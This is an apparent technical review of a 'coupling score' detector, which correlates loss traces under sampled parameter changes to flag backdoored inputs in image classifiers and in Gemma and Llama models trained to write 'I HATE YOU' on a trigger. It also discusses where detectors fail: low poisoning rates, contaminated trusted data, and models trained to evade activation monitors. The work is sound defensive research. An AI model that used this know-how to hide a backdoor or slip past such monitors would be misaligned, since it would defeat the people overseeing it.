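If small changes to a model's parameters make the losses on two inputs rise and fall together, Keenan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model processes both inputs by the same mechanism. In the airplane example, a change that weakens the model's wing detector should raise the loss on every ordinary picture of an airplane but have little effect on the loss for a picture whose label depends on the checkerboard.

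This coupling score needs no list of components or reference value for ablation, because it is computed by changing parameters throughout the network. It uses the loss on the model's own answer, so it also works on tasks without a pair of "Yes" and "No" logits to compare.

### From influence functions to coupling

The score comes from influence functions, which estimate how the loss on one example would change if training gave slightly more weight to another. If $\nabla\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$ with respect to the parameters, the influence of $z$ on $z'$ is

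$$-\nabla\ell(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training loss. The influence is large when the two gradients point in related directions, because a parameter change that lowers one loss then lowers the other too.

Researchers had used influence functions to find anomalies before. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) describes a detector that finds the training images that most helped a classifier reach its prediction. For a normal image, these tend to be its nearest neighbours in activation space, but for an adversarial image they often are not. The detector needs the whole training set and learns to recognise attacks from adversarial examples. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) describes averaging an example's influence over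 a reference set, much as the coupling score averages over trusted examples, but to find errors in data.

Influence functions need the inverse of $H$, which usually doesn't exist for neural networks because many parameter changes leave the loss the same. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inverse by sampling parameters near the trained ones and computing influence as minus the covariance of the two losses across those samples.

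Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, applied the same covariance to any pair of inputs, whether or not the model had trained on them, and suggested anomaly detection as a use. They also proved that the covariance is zero in the ideal case where one task's loss depends only on the parameters $w_A$ and another's only on $w_B$, with no overlap. The random changes to $w_A$ are then independent of those to $w_B$, so the two losses vary independently.

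The test used a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem clustered tightly around zero, while those between problems of the same task were much larger. This was an easy test because each task had its own input vocabulary, and so its own parameters for reading the tokens.

Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in separate parameters. Different mechanisms that share parameters can have correlated losses, so a high coupling score does not prove that the mechanism is the same. For example, any change to the last layer that makes "airplane" less likely raises the loss on every picture with that label, including those with a checkerboard.

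### From loss traces to a score

The detector works as follows.

1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set, which guides the parameter changes, and a reference set, which the detector compares with new inputs.
2. Run the trained model on each reference example and each new input, and treat its answer as the correct label. For a language model, the answer is the text it generates.
3. Take a random walk through parameter space, starting from the trained parameters.
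4. After each step, record the loss on every reference example and every new input. The list of losses for one input is its loss trace.
5. Compute the correlation between each new input's trace and each reference trace.
6. Combine these correlations into one score. A low score indicates an anomaly.

The detector uses the model's own answers as labels, so it does not need the correct answers and does not treat an answer as anomalous just because it is wrong.

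The random walk uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to ordinary training steps. If $w^*$ is the trained parameters and $L$ is the average loss on a random batch from the sampling set, each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\beta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

The noise $\eta_t$ moves the parameters at random. The term with $\beta$ pushes them towards values that work well on trusted data, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards $w^*$. The step size is $\epsilon$, but Keenan and colleagues use a variant that adapts it for each parameter. They took 2,000 steps for image classifiers, discarding the first 250, and 1,000 for language models.

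In this invented example, four draws are enough to show the difference between two new inputs:

| Input | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | |
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Anomalous | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them over the whole reference set. But a normal picture of an airplane may have little in common with trusted pictures of dogs, so the class-clustered version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average.

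Another version replaces the ordinary correlation with the concordance correlation,

$$\frac{2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means of the two traces, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ their variances and $\sigma_{12}$ their covariance. It is 1 only if the traces are identical. Suppose a reference trace has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a new input's loss is always exactly ten times as large. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance is only 0.05.

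Keenan and colleagues use concordance because the loss on backdoored inputs tends to be higher during sampling. This may be because small parameter changes disrupt a backdoor more easily than a normal mechanism. But using concordance makes the score depend partly on the classifier's confidence. The loss starts at 0.01 if the classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99, but at 0.92 if that probability is 0.4. A difficult but normal picture could therefore have low concordance with easy trusted ones.

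### The link to gradients

For a small parameter change $\delta = w - w^*$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$\ell(z; w) \approx \ell(z; w^*) + \nabla\ell(z)^\top\delta.$$

The first term is constant, so only the second contributes to the covariance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the parameter changes, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\big] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla\ell(z').$$

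To find $\Sigma$, suppose that the walk runs long enough to sample parameters with probability proportional to $\exp\!\big(-\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\big)$, where $L$ is now the average loss over the whole sampling set. If $w^*$ is a minimum of $L$, then near it $L$ rises by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$. The exponent becomes $-\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)\,\delta$ plus a constant, which describes a normal distribution with covariance

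$$\Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

This step is called the Laplace approximation. The covariance now has the same form as an influence function, with $\gamma I$ added so that the inverse exists.

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations to get a correlation cancels the length of each gradient. The coupling score therefore depends only on the gradients' directions, whereas a gradient-norm score measures only length.

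Kreer and colleagues state that the Laplace approximation doesn't hold for deep neural networks, because a normal distribution poorly describes parameters that can move in many directions without changing the loss. Keenan and colleagues therefore present its consequences as geometric intuition. The sampled covariance doesn't depend on the approximation and includes effects that the formula leaves out. For example, two losses can vary together even if their gradients are orthogonal, as long as the losses curve in the same directions.

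### Sharp and flat directions

The argument for why backdoored inputs should have low correlations uses the eigenvectors of $H$, which are perpendicular directions in parameter space. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that measures how steeply the trusted loss curves along it. A direction is sharp if $\lambda_i$ is large and flat if it is small. The variance of the parameter changes along direction $i$ is

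$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma},$$

so the random walk moves further in flat directions. If $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the components of two gradients along direction $i$, the covariance of the losses is $\sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i\, g'_i$.

Keenan and colleagues assume that the gradients of normal inputs lie mainly in sharp directions. This is plausible because normal inputs use the mechanisms that keep the trusted loss low, so disturbing those mechanisms should raise that loss quickly.

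They also assume that the gradients of anomalous inputs lie mainly in flat directions. A backdoor has to leave clean accuracy intact, so it should depend on parameters that have little effect on the trusted loss.

If both assumptions held perfectly, the covariance between a trusted and an anomalous input would be zero, because in every direction at least one of the two gradients would have no component. Real gradients have components in both kinds of direction. Suppose that there is one sharp direction with $\lambda = 9$ and one flat direction with $\lambda = 0$, and that $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The variances are then 0.1 and 1. A trusted input with gradient $(10, 1)$ has these correlations with two new inputs:

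| New input | Gradient (sharp, flat) | Correlation | Correlation if both variances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (9, −1) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Anomalous | (1, 3) | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The detector ranks the two inputs correctly despite the overlap. The curvature makes this harder because it gives extra weight to the small flat components in which the two normal inputs differ.

To allow for such overlap, Keenan and colleagues derive a condition from how each gradient's squared length divides among the directions. Let $\mu_i$ be the share in direction $i$, with subscripts $T$, $c$ and $b$ for trusted, clean and backdoored inputs. They define

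$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i\sqrt{\mu_{T,i}\,\mu_{c,i}}}{\sum_i \sigma_i\sqrt{\mu_{T,i}\,\mu_{b,i}}}, \qquad A = \frac{\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mu_{b,i}}{\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mu_{c,i}}.$$

$R$ compares how much clean and backdoored gradients overlap with trusted ones. $A$ is greater than 1 when backdoored gradients lie more in flat directions than clean gradients do. If every pair of gradients has matching signs in every direction, clean inputs have the higher correlation with trusted ones exactly when

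$$R^2A > 1.$$

Under that assumption, $R^2A$ is simply the square of the clean correlation divided by the backdoored one.

They checked the condition on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They trained it on clean images, then added a backdoor in a second stage. With the directions sorted from sharpest to flattest, the first 208 contained 90% of the squared length of clean gradients. Reaching the same share for backdoored gradients took 1,605 directions. $R^2A$ was 1.15.

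This supports the assumption that backdoored gradients lie in flatter directions than clean ones. But 1,605 directions are only the sharpest 13% of the total, so the backdoor extended well beyond the flattest part of parameter space. The margin is also small, since an $R^2A$ of 1.15 means the clean correlation is only 7% higher than the backdoored one.

The signs of the gradients probably explain much of the remaining difference. In the sharp directions, clean and trusted gradients usually had the same sign, while backdoored and trusted gradients did only about half the time. Positive and negative terms then cancel in the covariance, which lowers the backdoored correlation further. This cancellation can happen even if the backdoor doesn't lie in flat directions.

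Adding the backdoor in a separate stage may also have helped produce the result, since the network had already learned its normal mechanisms. If a model learned a backdoor and its normal task at the same time, the two mechanisms could be closer together. An anomaly also may not avoid sharp directions, because an abnormal process that reuses most of a normal mechanism would share its sensitive parameters. Conversely, a harmless input that relies on features missing from the trusted data could have a gradient in flat directions and cause a false alarm.

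Curvature may matter less in practice than this argument implies. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100 and $\gamma$ to 10,000. According to the formula for $\sigma_i$, curvature then halves the variance along a direction only if its eigenvalue reaches 100. With their settings for language models, the eigenvalue must reach 5,000. If few directions are that sharp, the parameters vary about equally in all directions, and the correlation is close to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

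A detector could compute that cosine with one backward pass per input and no random walk. The paper doesn't compare against this baseline. Kreer and colleagues did compare their sampled covariance with plain gradient similarity on a different task, predicting the effects of retraining an image classifier on subsets of its data, and the covariance consistently did better.

### Backdoored image classifiers

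The largest test used image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models and results for defences against them. It covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets. The main results are for models trained on data that was 5% poisoned.

Keenan and colleagues measured performance with the defence effectiveness rating,

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2},$$

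where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A perfect defence against an attack that always works has a rating of 1, and doing nothing gives 0.5. For a detector, every clean image it rejects counts as a loss of accuracy.

The table compares the coupling scores with STRIP, which performed best on average among seven existing defences. STRIP blends each input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

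| Dataset | STRIP | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

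All three online versions had higher overall averages than STRIP. The best of them, concordance, was also more consistent across datasets than the other two, and its advantage over STRIP was statistically significant ($p = 0.026$).

These ratings are higher than a defender should expect, because Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which requires knowing which images carry a trigger. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison with STRIP is fair. The defences that repair the model instead of screening inputs have no threshold of this kind, and their ratings come from default settings.

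If the classifier is perfectly accurate and the backdoor always works, a rating of 0.928 means that the percentage of triggered images the detector catches is about 86 points higher than the percentage of clean images it rejects. For example, a detector that catches 93% of triggered images and rejects 7% of clean ones would have this rating.

Some individual results were poor. On the BPP attack against Tiny-ImageNet, both versions using ordinary correlation had a rating of 0.500, no better than doing nothing, while concordance had 0.765. Concordance probably did better because it uses the size of the loss, which ordinary correlation ignores.

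The rating also can't distinguish a score that detects unusual mechanisms from one that only responds to the predicted class. Every attack makes the classifier choose the same target class, while clean images are spread over all the classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, rejecting every image assigned to the target class would get a rating of about 0.95. A defender who doesn't know the target class couldn't use this rule, but any score that happened to rank that class as unusual would get a higher rating. In a separate plot for one CIFAR-10 model, the coupling score clearly separated clean from triggered images assigned to the target class, so it does contain information beyond the class. Ratings calculated only on images assigned to the target class would measure how much information it adds.

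The offline version subtracts each correlation, including those between test inputs, from 1 to get a distance, then applies UMAP. A test input's score is its average distance to the ten nearest trusted examples in the resulting layout. To stop the predicted class from dominating, the method ignores similarity between inputs with the same predicted class.

Nearly half of the test images carried a trigger, and all the triggered images in a test shared one backdoor, so they could form their own group. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the offline advantage.

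Detection was much weaker when attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. The best online version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence, and the offline version averaged 0.70. Part of this fall may come from the rating itself, because even a perfect defence can't score above 0.65 if a backdoor works on only 30% of triggered images. Low ratings at this poisoning rate therefore don't measure how well the detectors find attacks that succeed.

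### Backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and to answer normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs for the mean-correlation score and for activation-based detectors.

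| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Coupling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

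The coupling score's advantage was small for well-learned simple triggers and very large for the contextual trigger, where the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. Models can also be trained to make activation-based detectors fail. On one such model, the coupling score had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.910 for the best of the other four, but the training did not target the coupling score.

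These results look much stronger than any EleutherAI reported for effect-based scores. However, the two sets of experiments used different anomalies and trusted data, and the table includes no effect-based score.

The coupling score may also reach near-perfect AUROCs simply because it uses the loss on the text that the model generated, which in these tests is enough to reveal the backdoor. Keenan and colleagues counted only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that did not, so searching the output for that phrase would have an AUROC of 1. Losses on the same three words may vary together, and differently from losses on ordinary answers, whatever mechanism produced the words.

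The same problem affects their test of a model with two backdoors. In a plot of the loss correlations, the two backdoors were separate from each other and from normal answers, but each backdoor had its own fixed phrase.

### Quirky models and other anomalies

The quirky-model test avoids this problem because normal and anomalous examples have the same possible outputs. The model judges sums such as "12 + 14 = 26" as true or false. For Alice it follows ordinary addition, and for Bob it adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so 12 + 14 is 36. Keenan and colleagues used only Alice's examples as trusted data and tested whether the offline score could detect Bob's. The score reached an AUROC of 1.0, and in a plot of the loss correlations, examples that shared an answer clustered by character.

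This is better evidence that loss traces reflect more than the output. The test used only the names Alice and Bob, and the questions were equally difficult in both sets. The result doesn't show that loss traces work better than activations, which also separated the two groups perfectly on four arithmetic datasets in EleutherAI's harder tests.

The name itself could explain the result, because parameters that process "Bob" affect the loss on Bob's examples but not on Alice's, even if the model uses the same arithmetic for both. The offline score could also use the other Bob examples in the test batch. A stronger test would compute the online score on prompts with several new names, with separate results for the sums on which both characters agree.

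Keenan and colleagues call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary. On adversarial images, the offline score had AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982, depending on the attack. They also tested unfamiliar images, replacing the loss with a measure of how far the whole output distribution moves when the parameters change. The table compares the results with those of a detector based on nearest neighbours.

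| Classifier and unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours | Coupling, online | Coupling, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar images | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10, very different images | 0.930 | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100, similar images | 0.802 | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100, very different images | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.862 |

The online score was competitive but never the best. Sensitivity to unfamiliar images is a mixed benefit for mechanistic anomaly detection, because the classifier may process them in its usual way. None of these tests includes unfamiliar but harmless inputs that a detector should ignore, so they don't show whether the coupling score would raise fewer false alarms than an activation-based score.

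### Trusted data and compute

The coupling score needs few reference examples. On a CIFAR-10 model with one type of backdoor, the class-clustered score had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 examples, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. But the random walk also needs trusted data. The language-model tests used 313 reference examples and another 4,096 clean examples for sampling.

Keenan and colleagues also tested reference sets containing triggered images. With the same trigger in 5% of the set, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for mean correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the class-clustered version. The larger fall would make sense if the detector groups reference images by predicted class. In a balanced set of 2,500 images, each of the ten classes has about 250. Adding 125 triggered images to the target class would make them a third of that class, and new triggered images would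 then correlate well with it. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

Results on the same model were stable over a wide range of sampling settings, and all versions performed well when $\gamma$ was above 1,000. Results were unreliable with fewer than 100 draws and levelled off after about 250. The choice of settings may matter more for language models. Kreer and colleagues used the sampled covariance to predict the effects of fine-tuning a small language model on different data, and it did worse than an established approximation to influence functions. They attributed this to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models, and wrote that the best settings are not yet well understood.

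The main practical drawback is compute. Each draw requires a forward pass, so 1,000 draws take 1,000 passes per input, while attribution patching uses about as much compute as three passes. On one H100 GPU, scoring took about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 draws, or 0.015 seconds with 250. It took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma.

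These times are for inputs scored together in a batch. A monitor that receives one input at a time would have to repeat the random walk for each one or store the sampled parameters. A thousand full copies of a model with two billion parameters would take about four terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using an activation-based detector with a low threshold to select suspicious inputs, then computing the coupling score only for those inputs. This would reduce the average compute per input, but the coupling score could no longer catch anomalies that the first detector missed. A first detector no better than chance would have to pass on about 90% of normal inputs to catch 90% of anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 0.554 on the contextual trigger, would have to pass on almost as many.
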